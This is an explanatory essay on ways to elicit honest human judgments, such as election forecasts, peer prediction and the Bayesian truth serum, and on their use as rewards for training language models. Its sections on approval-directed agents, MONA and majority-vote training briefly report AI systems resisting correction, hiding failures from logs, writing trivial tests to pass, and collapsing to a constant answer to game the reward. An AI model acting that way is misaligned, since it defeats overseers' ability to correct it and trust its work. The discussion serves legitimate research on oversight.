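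Instructions often leave raters to work out whether to judge quality themselves or predict what others would approve of. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own views. If contractors interpret it differently, the dataset mixes answers to different questions, which may partly explain why raters often disagree.

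### Asking voters who will win

Election surveys provide the best evidence that predictions can beat people's reports about themselves. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) compared the same American survey respondents' answers to two questions: whom they intended to vote for and who they thought would win. They looked at 345 state-level presidential races between 1952 and 2008, with an average of only 38 respondents each. They also collected other polls from several countries, using polls that included both questions.

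| Data | Number of races or polls | Majority expectation was right | Majority intention was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State races | 345 | 80.9% | 69.3% |
| Other polls, up to 90 days before the election | 338 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Other polls, 91 to 180 days before | 91 | 73.6% | 56.0% |
| Other polls, more than 180 days before | 205 | 47.8% | 62.9% |

In the 76 state races where the two questions pointed to different winners, the expectation question was correct about three times as often as the other. More than six months before an election, however, it did no better than chance. Rothschild and Wolfers weren't sure why, but they suggest elsewhere that the question works best once voters are engaged enough to know what their friends and family think.

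Their explanation for its success is that each respondent reports the result of a small private poll. In the simplest version of their model, a respondent knows how m people will vote, including themselves, and names whichever candidate is ahead among them. If a candidate's true share of the vote is v, then approximately

P(a respondent expects the candidate to win) = Φ(2√m × (v − 1/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the size of the lead into a probability. The survey answers fit an m of about 11. Since friends tend to vote alike, a respondent would need to know about 20 people's intentions to have as much information as 11 randomly chosen voters would provide.

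Suppose the winning candidate has 55% support. A randomly chosen respondent then has a 55% chance of intending to vote for that candidate and a 63% chance of expecting them to win. With 38 independent respondents, the majority intention would identify the winner about 73% of the time, and the majority expectation about 95% of the time. The real improvement was smaller, partly because respondents in the same state aren't fully independent.

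The expectation question can also make up for an unrepresentative sample. Rothschild and Wolfers forecast vote shares using only the expectations of people who planned to vote Democrat, adjusted for their optimism. The typical error was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 7.5 when they used the whole sample's voting intentions. When they used only Republican voters' expectations, the error was 6.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the whole sample's intentions. By the same logic, a rating team that differs from a chatbot's users might still predict what those users like, provided its members know enough of those users.

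Pooling expectations helps only if respondents know different things. If everyone relied on the same newspaper, a thousand expectations would be no more informative than one. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that very little of the variation in expectations came from information that all the voters in a race shared. By contrast, raters who predict each other's votes from an answer's length or fluency all see the same cue, so pooling their predictions adds little.

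### Asking about people they know

Asking respondents about their friends makes better use of what they know first-hand. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) asked people in two American polls before the 2016 presidential election what percentage of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. The survey company GfK ran one poll, and the University of Southern California (USC) ran the other.

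| Poll and states | State winners predicted from people's own intentions | State winners predicted from their social circles |
|---|---|---|
| GfK, all states | 65% | 67% |
| GfK, swing states | 46% | 82% |
| USC, all states | 61% | 77% |
| USC, swing states | 64% | 73% |

There were only 11 swing states, so the gain there was four states in one poll and one in the other. The social-circle question was worse than people's own intentions at predicting the national gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Its error was 4.4 points compared with 0.9 in the GfK poll, and 6.0 compared with 3.6 in the USC poll.

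The USC poll also asked who would win, and respondents gave Clinton a 53.4% chance and Trump 42.5%. Galesic and colleagues suggest that media forecasts of a Clinton victory may have influenced these answers. People could draw on their own conversations when asked about friends, but they had to guess about the country partly from second-hand reports.

The method has since done well elsewhere. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Dutch and Swedish elections. CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) counts eight elections in which the method beat the usual question. In Austria in 2024, the method cut the average error in parties' vote shares from 3 points to 1.9. It can still point to the wrong winner. In 2020, as Galesic acknowledged, it suggested that Trump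 might narrowly win the Electoral College. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) models how political polarisation in social networks can weaken the method's advantage over standard polls.

A developer could use the method to find out which style of answer most users prefer. Raters may know less about their friends' taste in chatbot answers than about their friends' politics, so the gain could be smaller.

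But an election is a special case because the votes decide who wins, whereas an answer's errors don't depend on how people vote. In the fluent-error example, raters asked which answer most people will choose would accurately predict that A, the fluent answer, will win, even though A contains the error.

### Paying people to match a norm

Paying people to match each other's ratings makes sense when researchers want to know what people think others would consider appropriate. Krupka and Weber did this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* to measure social norms, which they define as shared perceptions of how appropriate an action is. They asked 199 people to rate actions from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. The payment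 gave them a reason not to report their personal preferences.

One group rated the choices of someone who has $10 and can give some of it to a stranger who has nothing. Another group rated a version in which both people start with $5 and one can give money to the other or take it. The possible final amounts are the same, but ending up with $8 means giving $2 in the first version and taking $3 in the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating was −0.44 for giving $2 and −0.67 for taking $3.

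Krupka and Weber then had a different group make these choices with real money. They predicted from the ratings that more people would choose an equal split when the alternative was taking money. After they excluded the few people who gave away more than half, 17% chose an equal split in the giving version and 37% did in the taking version. The ratings reflected something that influenced other people's choices, even though nobody had been paid for an honest personal opinion.

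The method has the same weakness as output agreement, since people can match on anything that stands out. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because participants might have chosen it just to match each other, whatever the norm was. In *The coordinating power of social norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) tested the method on more than 3,000 people in experiments where other answers also stood out. It held up well, especially when people had clear expectations about what counts as appropriate. This is somewhat reassuring for questions about ordinary politeness, but less so for contested questions.

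Researchers also need to specify whose norm they mean. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had participants rate tipping and punctuality, whose norms differ between countries, while trying to match the ratings of people from different reference groups. They collected participants' personal beliefs separately, without paying them to match anyone. A developer who wants to know local customs could do the same, so that nobody later mistakes the predicted norm for the raters' own views. Even a well-measured norm can differ from what most people privately think, if they are wrong about each other's views.

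### When people misread each other

Predictions of other people's reactions can be inaccurate even when they are the right data to collect. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) asked raters with different political leanings whether online comments about politics offended them. They also collected vicarious labels, in which a rater predicts whether a comment would offend someone with different politics. Neither human raters nor language models could reliably predict how people of a given political leaning would respond. A developer who asked only one party's supporters what offends the other party would therefore get unreliable answers.

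*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested guesses about individuals. In the study, 123 people submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked the emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then guessed the writer's emotions. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, all now superseded, did the same task.

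| Who guessed | Share of guessed emotions that were right | Share of the author's emotions they found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

These figures are averages across emotions, and a perfect combined score would be 1. Taking a majority vote didn't solve the problem. The majority's agreement with the author's label ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models generally agreed with each other more than the people did, so a buyer who looked only at agreement would have overestimated how well the models matched the authors' labels.

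Unlike these annotators, the election respondents knew the people they were asked about. Their mistakes could also cancel out, because the researchers needed only a total. The annotators had to infer a stranger's state of mind from a single post. A rater who guesses what a prompt's writer wanted, as InstructGPT's contractors did, has a task closer to the annotators' than to the election respondents'. When the user's own view is what matters, it is better to ask the user than to ask someone else to imagine it.

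### Training an AI to seek an overseer's approval

Some safety researchers have proposed making approval the target of an AI system's behaviour. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings.

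Christiano contrasts approval-directed agents with agents that pursue a fixed goal. If designers specify the goal badly, a goal-directed agent may have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching the goal. An approval-directed agent should avoid resisting if it expects the overseer to disapprove of resistance. It also doesn't need a complete description of what people value, only good predictions of what one person would endorse.

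The proposal depends on considered ratings. An agent aiming for quick reactions, such as ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings, would learn to flatter. If it aimed for the overseer's considered view instead, it would flatter only if the overseer still approved of it after reflection. The overseer must also understand the action well enough to judge it. Christiano suggests giving the overseer help from AI systems, because a person working alone might not see what is wrong with a capable agent's plan. Without that help, the agent could earn high ratings by hiding its errors, like the software installer that kept failures out of its log.

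Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets a kind of cheating that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In simplified form, the two methods train an action at step t on

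ordinary training: reward at step t + all later rewards

MONA: reward at step t + the overseer's approval of step t

The training is myopic, meaning that later rewards don't affect the score for an earlier action, but the overseer still considers whether the action is likely to be useful in the future when deciding how much to approve of it.

In one of the team's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. As an invented example, suppose the model's program passes thorough tests half the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training then gives the thorough tests an average reward of 0.5 and the trivial ones 1. If an overseer reads the tests before the program is written and scores the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2, MONA favours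 the thorough tests.

The overseer can avoid rewarding a multi-step trick without understanding all of it. If a step helps only because it sets up later cheating, an overseer who sees no use for it has no reason to approve it, and the later reward can't reinforce it. But the overseer needs enough foresight to recognise steps worth taking. A brilliant step that looks pointless gets no extra approval either, so the model may perform worse than one trained on results.

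MONA also can't correct a mistake in the approval itself. An overseer who reads quickly and likes fluent writing would approve a fluent error in a single step. Having the overseer wait and approve whichever steps later earned high rewards wouldn't help, because that would bring back the incentive MONA removes.

Both proposals have the AI system predict or seek approval, but they need an overseer who judges each action on its merits. If a developer hires raters as the overseer and pays them to agree with each other, the system learns to satisfy people who are guessing what others will approve of.

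### What people think and what is so

Before collecting predictions, a developer can ask whether the question is about what people think or what is true. An accurate prediction is a good answer to the first kind of question, but for the second it can at best reflect what other people know, and those people may be wrong.

Coyne's own examples show how this works in practice, and they add a case that the test doesn't settle.

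| Question for raters | What settles it | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers' choice | A prediction of what the designers want |
| Do people find it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | The community's standards | Reactions from a representative sample, or predictions from people who know the community |
| Is this advice about a medication dose correct? | The facts | The judgment of raters who can check |
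| Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election, or decline to answer? | A legitimate decision | The votes of a representative group |

The election question is partly factual, since the election had a winner. But Coyne argues that whether a chatbot should take a stance or refuse to answer also raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A representative who votes for the position they expect the majority to hold gives up the vote they were chosen to cast.

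A rater who can't check a medication dose might do better by predicting what a pharmacist would say than by trusting their own impression. The prediction is useful because pharmacists know about doses. Predicting what most other raters would say doesn't have this advantage. A developer who can ask a pharmacist doesn't need the rater's guess. Otherwise, the developer should at least record it as a guess, so that nobody counts it as another independent check.

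How the developer combines the answers also matters. On a question of fact, a majority verdict can be reasonable if raters judge independently and are usually right. On a question about community standards, a 70–30 split is the finding, and recording only the majority's view omits the disagreement. Payment rules that ask for both an opinion and a prediction of others' answers, such as the Bayesian truth serum, depend on keeping the opinion separate from the prediction.

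Most preference labels combine several of these questions. When a rater says one answer is more helpful, the choice may reflect its accuracy, tone and length. Coyne recommends separating these qualities and choosing raters, instructions and checks to suit each one. In the fluent-error example, the developer could ask people who can check the claim which answer is correct, and ask a broader group which one most users would enjoy reading. The developer would then have to decide how much a pleasant style should offset an error. With a single combined label, each rater makes that decision separately and leaves no record of it.

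## Payment rules that compare answers with peers' predictions

In the fluent-error example, a checker paid for agreeing with other raters votes for A, the fluent answer with the error, because 57.5% of raters will choose it. But finding the error also led the checker to expect 42.5% of raters to choose B, the correct answer, far more than someone who missed the error would expect. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that reward this change in expectations, so that a rater can profit from reporting a view they expect to be in the minority.

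### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A rater reports only what they observed. The company uses that report to forecast another rater's report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%, so 65% of experiences are positive. A rater who has a bad experience should think the product is probably bad, but should still expect the next rater to have a 54% chance of being pleased. So under output agreement, this rater would report a good experience. Peer prediction instead uses the rater's report to forecast what another rater will report, and pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that rater's actual report.

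| Report after a bad experience | Implied chance that the other rater is pleased | Score if the other is pleased | Score if the other is displeased | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Good (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Honest reports earn the most on average because a logarithmic score has its highest expected value when the forecast matches what the rater believes. Adding a constant keeps the payments positive, and multiplying the scores by a larger number gives raters a reason to work. That number may have to be large, because in this example trying the product raises the expected score by only 0.024 points over reporting "good" without looking. To compensate raters for 10 cents' worth of effort, the company would have to pay about $4.15 per point, and a rater's payment could then vary by $3.74 depending on what one other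 person reported.

The company also needs to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. For preference labels, the company would need to know how often fluent answers contain errors and how often raters notice them, which is much of what it hired the raters to find out.

The rule also doesn't stop raters from scoring higher by lying together. If everyone reports a good experience, everyone scores −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. Each rater does best by going along with the others, which doesn't require trying the product.

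A third difficulty is that some raters have a hint about someone else's opinion, like the worker in Prendergast's model. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring rule can separate this worker's own finding from the hint. They recommend asking about several qualities separately, so that whatever else a rater has noticed doesn't help predict other raters' reports. A company could ask which answer is more accurate and, separately, which reads better.

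### Asking raters for the forecast

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the company to know these background figures. Each person gives their own answer and also forecasts what share of people will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(your forecast / actual share)]

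The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts, calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into a percentage. The second part of the score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

In the fluent-error example, suppose the 70% of raters who don't check forecast that 15% will choose B. That forecast is sensible if they think hidden errors are rare, because without an error B would get only the 14% of votes that come from non-checkers who like the plainer answer. The checkers know about the error and correctly forecast 42.5%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 20.5% for B and 75.6% for A. B's actual share is about twice its predicted share, so a vote for B earns ln(0.425 / 0.205), or +0.73. A vote for A earns ln(0.575 / 0.756), or −0.27.

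| Rater | Score for the vote | Score for the forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker who votes B | +0.73 | 0 | +0.73 |
| Checker who votes A | −0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Non-checker who votes B | +0.73 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Non-checker who votes A | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

A checker now gains a full point by reporting the error, even though most raters vote the other way. The rule also rewards checking, because checkers make better forecasts.

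### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can help a company combine votes, whether or not it pays raters by their scores. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share most exceeds its average forecast. In the example, B's average forecast is 23.3% and its actual share is 42.5%, so the rule chooses B even though B lost the vote. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page describes the forecasts as revealing meta-knowledge, or what people know about other people's knowledge.

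Protecting checkers from pressure to conform still left A ahead, because most raters hadn't found the error. The surprisingly popular rule is a substantial improvement because it can recover the right answer from the same votes without extra checking. But whether it does depends entirely on the forecasts, as the next table shows using the same votes in every row.

| Non-checkers' forecast for B | Checkers' forecast for B | Average forecast for B | Score for voting B | Score for voting A | Surprisingly popular answer |
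|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42.5% | 23.3% | +0.73 | −0.27 | B |
| 50% | 42.5% | 47.8% | −0.11 | +0.10 | A |
| 15% | 90% | 37.5% | +0.50 | +0.25 | B |
| 25% | 90% | 44.5% | +0.15 | +0.34 | A |

In the second row, non-checkers have heard that fluent answers often hide errors, and they expect half of all raters to catch this one. B then gets fewer votes than predicted, and a checker who votes for it loses money. If the checkers forecast correctly, the method fails whenever non-checkers expect more than 42.5% of the votes to go to B.

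In the last two rows, the checkers assume that nearly everyone has found the error, much as Cornand and Heinemann's players assumed that their partners saw what they saw. That mistake alone doesn't reverse the result, but it narrows the margin enough that A wins if non-checkers raise their forecast from 15% to 25%.

Tests of the surprisingly popular rule have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews several. Prelec and colleagues found that the rule picked the right answer more often than majority votes or votes weighted by confidence. Wilkening and colleagues later found no significant improvement over either. Palley and Soll tested related ways of combining forecasts and found that the benefit shrank as the tasks became more realistic. For basketball results, error was only about 1% lower than with a simple average.

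### What the truth serum assumes

Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and changes them only in response to their own impression of the item. Under this assumption, people with different opinions should make different forecasts of their peers' answers. Lehmann notes that people in public datasets often start with very different beliefs, and that no study using the truth serum has reported checking the assumption, although the forecasts make it easy to check.

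The assumption also fails in the fluent-error example. A non-checker who likes B for its plain style knows no more about the error than one who likes A, and both forecast 15%. The two expect the same score from any given vote, so the rule can't give both a reason to report their own preferences. It works for the checkers because what they found also helps them predict other people's votes.

The truth serum also needs a large group. With five raters, a single vote moves an answer's share by 20 percentage points, so a rater can noticeably change the result they are scored against. Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that the rule's guarantees require the number of reports on each task to grow without limit, which makes it too expensive for much paid labeling. A later version works with as few as three people, but they note that it lets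 everyone earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

In the original truth serum, raters can also coordinate without looking at the items. When the two parts of the score count equally, the group's scores always add up to zero, so honest raters average zero. If everyone votes for the more fluent answer and forecasts that nearly everyone else will too, they also average about zero, without having to check the answers.

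### Paying more for a match on a rare answer

Asking raters for a forecast on every item takes time. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested a simpler rule, the peer truth serum, which uses the share of earlier answers on similar tasks in place of a forecast. Raters earn money only when they match another rater, and the payment is larger if the answer is usually rare:

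payment for a match = c / R(answer)

Here c is a constant and R is the answer's usual share. Suppose raters choose the plainer of two answers in 15% of pairs and c is 10 cents. A match on the plainer answer, B, pays 67 cents, and a match on the more fluent one, A, pays 12 cents. A checker who has found the error expects a 42.5% chance of a match on B and a 57.5% chance of a match on A. Voting for B is therefore worth 28 cents on average and voting for A is worth 7 cents, so the checker votes for B.

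Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if the published shares match what raters expected beforehand, and if seeing an item raises a rater's estimate for their own answer by a larger factor than for any other answer. Raters don't have to agree on how much their estimates should rise. But if everyone agreed to vote for the plainer answer every time, they would all earn 67 cents a pair. Faltings and colleagues suggest preventing this by calculating the shares from the current batch and hiding them from raters, who then can't tell in advance which answer will pay the most.

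### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh dealt with blind agreement by comparing raters across many tasks. Their rule rewards two raters for agreeing on a task, but subtracts the agreement the company would expect from their answers to other tasks. Two people who call every item good always agree, but they earn nothing because the company would expect that agreement from their other answers.

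They proved that for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a post breaks a site's rules, working hard and reporting honestly is the equilibrium that pays every rater the most. This equilibrium becomes essentially the only one if each task has even a small chance of including a trusted rater who is right more than half the time. Other researchers argue, however, that checking answers directly against trusted ones works better.

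Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe a later version called correlated agreement. With two possible answers, a rater typically gains a point if their answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the peer's answer to a different, randomly chosen question. If raters usually choose the plainer answer 15% of the time, the checker's expected scores in the fluent-error example are:

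- voting for B: 42.5% − 15% = +0.275
- voting for A: 57.5% − 85% = −0.275

Again the checker does best by reporting the error, but this depends on how the company records votes. Preference datasets often record a rater's choice by the position of the chosen answer, and companies can randomise the positions, so that each gets about half of the votes whatever the raters think of fluency. The checker's expected score is then 42.5% − 50%, or −0.075, for B and +0.075 for A, so the checker votes with the majority. The peer truth serum has the same problem, because when both positions have a usual share of 50%, every match pays the same and the rule becomes output agreement again.

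A company could fix this by recording whether each rater chose the more or the less fluent answer, but it would have to know in advance which cue raters were likely to follow. Suppose raters all choose the longer answer instead, and the longer answer is equally likely to be the more or the less fluent one. Two raters then always match on the same pair but match only half the time on different pairs, so each earns +0.5. Careful raters who are independently right 80% of the time match on the same pair 68% of the time and earn only +0.18.

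These payment rules reward any information that raters share, whether it comes from judging the quality of chatbot answers or from following public cues such as length and tone. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't rule out rewards for following cues, because it assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess at random.

### Bonuses with a cutoff

Under all these rules, honest answers earn the most points on average. That is enough to make honesty the best strategy if each extra point is worth the same to a rater, but companies may pay a bonus only above a certain score or drop the lowest scorers. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty may not be the best strategy in such cases.

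Under the peer truth serum with the same payments as before, if a peer agrees with 40% of a rater's honest votes for the plainer answer, an honest rater gets the top payment of 67 cents on 6% of pairs and averages about 13 cents. Someone who always votes for the plainer answer without reading averages only 10 cents but gets the top payment on 15% of pairs. If a prize went only to people with a top payment on one randomly chosen pair, not reading would be the better strategy. Correlated agreement can have the opposite weakness. With only two questions, a rater who gives the same answer to both never gets the lowest possible score, while an honest rater sometimes does.

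Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. An honest rater must be at least as likely to reach any given cutoff score as a rater using any other strategy, provided that the other raters are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however the company turns scores into pay.

One way to meet this standard is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues had suggested for raters who dislike risk. However, the lottery makes pay depend more on luck. If a company holds a single lottery based on a rater's agreement score on 100 questions, the result is ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation, than the score itself. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers part of the lost sensitivity.

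The researchers' own rule, enforced agreement, needs no lottery when a question has two possible answers. The company sets a quota for each answer, such as 85 votes for the more fluent answer and 15 for the plainer one across 100 pairs. If a rater votes for the more fluent answer every time, the company randomly changes 15 of those votes before counting matches. Raters can't gain by favouring the popular answer, and do best by voting for the plainer one on the pairs where a peer is most likely to agree.

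In simulations based on labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a cutoff bonus needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The simulated raters were programmed to follow the theory, so the result can't show how people would respond. The rule also has the same recording problem as the others. A rater who always follows fluency chooses the left-hand answer about half the time, so a quota of 50 votes for each side would change few of their votes.

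### Correcting a shared bias

Faltings and colleagues tested whether payment rules could overcome a bias that affected all workers. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. They told some workers that images like this contained an average of 60 devices, told others that the average was 34, and told others nothing.

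Workers paid for ordinary agreement earned 1 cent, plus a 4-cent bonus if their count came within one of another worker's. The researchers used a simplified formula for the peer truth serum, with a 1-cent bonus for a match near the current average count and a 6-cent bonus for a match anywhere else. The table shows how far each group's average count was from the truth.

| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
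|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Agreement pay | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

After the misleading hint, the peer truth serum cut the error from 5.6 to 0.8, a statistically significant improvement over the flat fee (p = 0.009). Its advantage over agreement pay was not quite significant (p = 0.06). These results are encouraging for preference data, where fluency can mislead all raters in the same direction.

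The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers launched each payment scheme at a different time instead of assigning workers at random. They also guaranteed flat-fee workers 5 cents and the others 1 cent. When they repeated the flat-fee version at 1 cent, the error after the misleading hint was only 2.8. Paying less for answers near the average may also have warned workers not to trust the hint. The researchers acknowledge that their method requires the company to know the likely bias beforehand.

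The Bayesian truth serum had the largest error with no hint and with the hint of 60, and the second largest with the hint of 34, perhaps because it confused people. Under it, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and 78% found the instructions clear, compared with 95%.

### Other trials with people

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules of this kind and found "limited and generally weak" evidence that they make people more truthful. Lehmann concluded that it is too early to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

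In one trial, Gao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly, with the payments fully explained. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group on a flat fee reported more truthfully. The setup favoured the flat fee, because the game made it unusually easy to coordinate on false reports and honest reporting took no effort. But raters who work on one project for months would also have many chances to learn which answers pay more.

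Two other studies found small but significant improvements in data quality when participants were told the basic features of a version of the peer truth serum. In one, students graded each other's work, and in the other, workers reported information about themselves.

Better evidence on effort comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, in which people tried to identify which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. They could learn more by drawing a marble from the real box, but had to do an extra unpaid task first. The researchers fully explained the payments without suggesting that honest answers would earn more. People who bet on other participants' answers did more of the extra tasks than people paid a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the correct box. Those who did the extra work made more accurate choices.

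A bet like this is easier to explain than a logarithmic score. In the fluent-error example, a company could offer raters a bet that more than 25% of their peers will choose B. A checker who expects 42.5% should take the bet, and a non-checker who expects 15% should bet against it. But a later version of *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reports a separate 2025 study in which a very similar rule, the Bayesian market, made people no more truthful than just asking them.

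### Understanding the rule or trusting it

Most trials of the Bayesian truth serum haven't tested whether its payments work, because the researchers never explained the payments to participants. They told participants that honest answers would earn the most and asked them to trust this. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and concludes that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably. Lehmann counts the truth-serum scheme in Shaw and colleagues' experiment as an example of this method.

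The effect can be large when people have a reason to lie. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised, including some invented ones, and in some experiments paid them for every name they claimed to know. Telling people that the truth serum rewarded honesty almost eliminated the resulting overclaiming. In another experiment, people said they would hypothetically give 77% of their earnings to charity, while people who actually had to give the money gave 44%. With the truth-serum message, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%.

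A company could get the same effect by giving the message without using the rule. To test the payments themselves, researchers have to leave out the message or add something to it. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the message and showed participants their score after each question. Participants claimed to know fewer invented names as they went on, which is weak evidence that they learned from the scores. Frank and colleagues added running scores to the message in a study of coin flips and dice rolls, and the scores made little difference.

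Even the message doesn't always work. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier study by Schoenegger, in which the truth serum had changed answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility. Reviewers approved the replication plan before data collection began. The two told participants that MIT researchers had invented an algorithm for truth-telling, and paid a £1 bonus to the top third of scorers.

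Among 706 participants in four groups, the Bayesian truth serum group didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of the seven questions. On one question, the p-value was above the strict threshold of 0.007 by less than 0.00001. The study was large enough to detect an effect about the size of the original average effect, but could have missed a smaller one. The participants also had little reason to lie about these questions, unlike a rater who fears losing work for disagreeing.

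Making forecasts may itself affect raters' answers. In the study, a group that made forecasts alongside their own answers, with no bonus, differed significantly from the control group on one of the seven questions. This comparison was unplanned, so it is only weak evidence. Still, a company that wants raters' own views could reduce the risk by having them record all their votes before making any forecasts.

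Trust is also harder to justify here than when a company pays for matching a known right answer. When a rule scores forecasts against real events, forecasters do best by being honest, whatever others do. Under the truth serum, this holds only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions are met. In a study of energy price forecasts, Lehmann found a case where those assumptions apparently failed. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 51% would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have earned negative ones.

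Even when the assumptions hold, honest raters will sometimes earn less than dishonest ones by chance. Miller and colleagues expected some raters to blame honesty for these losses, and suggested that companies hire independent auditors to confirm that the rules work as promised. An auditor could check the calculations, but the promise also depends on how the other raters behave. If a rater finds an error that most others miss, votes for the correct answer and loses money because of the group's forecasts, that rater has good reason to stop believing the promise.

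## Peer-based scoring used to train and test language models

Developers can also use payment rules such as the Bayesian truth serum to score answers written by language models. The score can then serve as a reward in training instead of a payment. The rules compare many answers sampled from one model, or answers from several models, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

### Rewarding the most common answer

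The simplest reward of this kind is output agreement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the most common answer and nothing otherwise. Training with this reward raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

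The gains in mathematics are surprising because the most common answer is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the gains by how questions in a batch affect one another. Training adjusts the same parameters for every question, so a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors in the majority answers are unrelated, their effects cancel out. In one batch, training made the correct answer more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the most common answer was wrong.

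Errors don't cancel out when they are biased in the same direction. Training still pushed the model the same way after the researchers reversed 30% of the correct rewards at random, but not after they reversed 30% by a rule based on answer length. They expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions for the same reason. A general preference for fluent answers would also bias errors in the same direction.

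Repeated training on one question is riskier. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. If a model gives the correct answer 42.5% of the time and one wrong answer the rest of the time, three rounds of training, each with an optimisation strength of 1, reduce the correct answer's share to 21%, then 9%, then 4%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) points out that once the correct answer has vanished from the samples, even someone who could recognise it can't pick it out.

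A model can also earn the reward without solving the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example in which a model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers reasoned correctly through a problem, then gave 0 as its final answer. If every sample ends in 0, every sample gets the full reward. Raters who always vote for the longer answer are in a similar equilibrium, but each rater has to predict the others' votes. Samples from one model share the same parameters, so training changes their answers together.

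### The truth serum as a training reward

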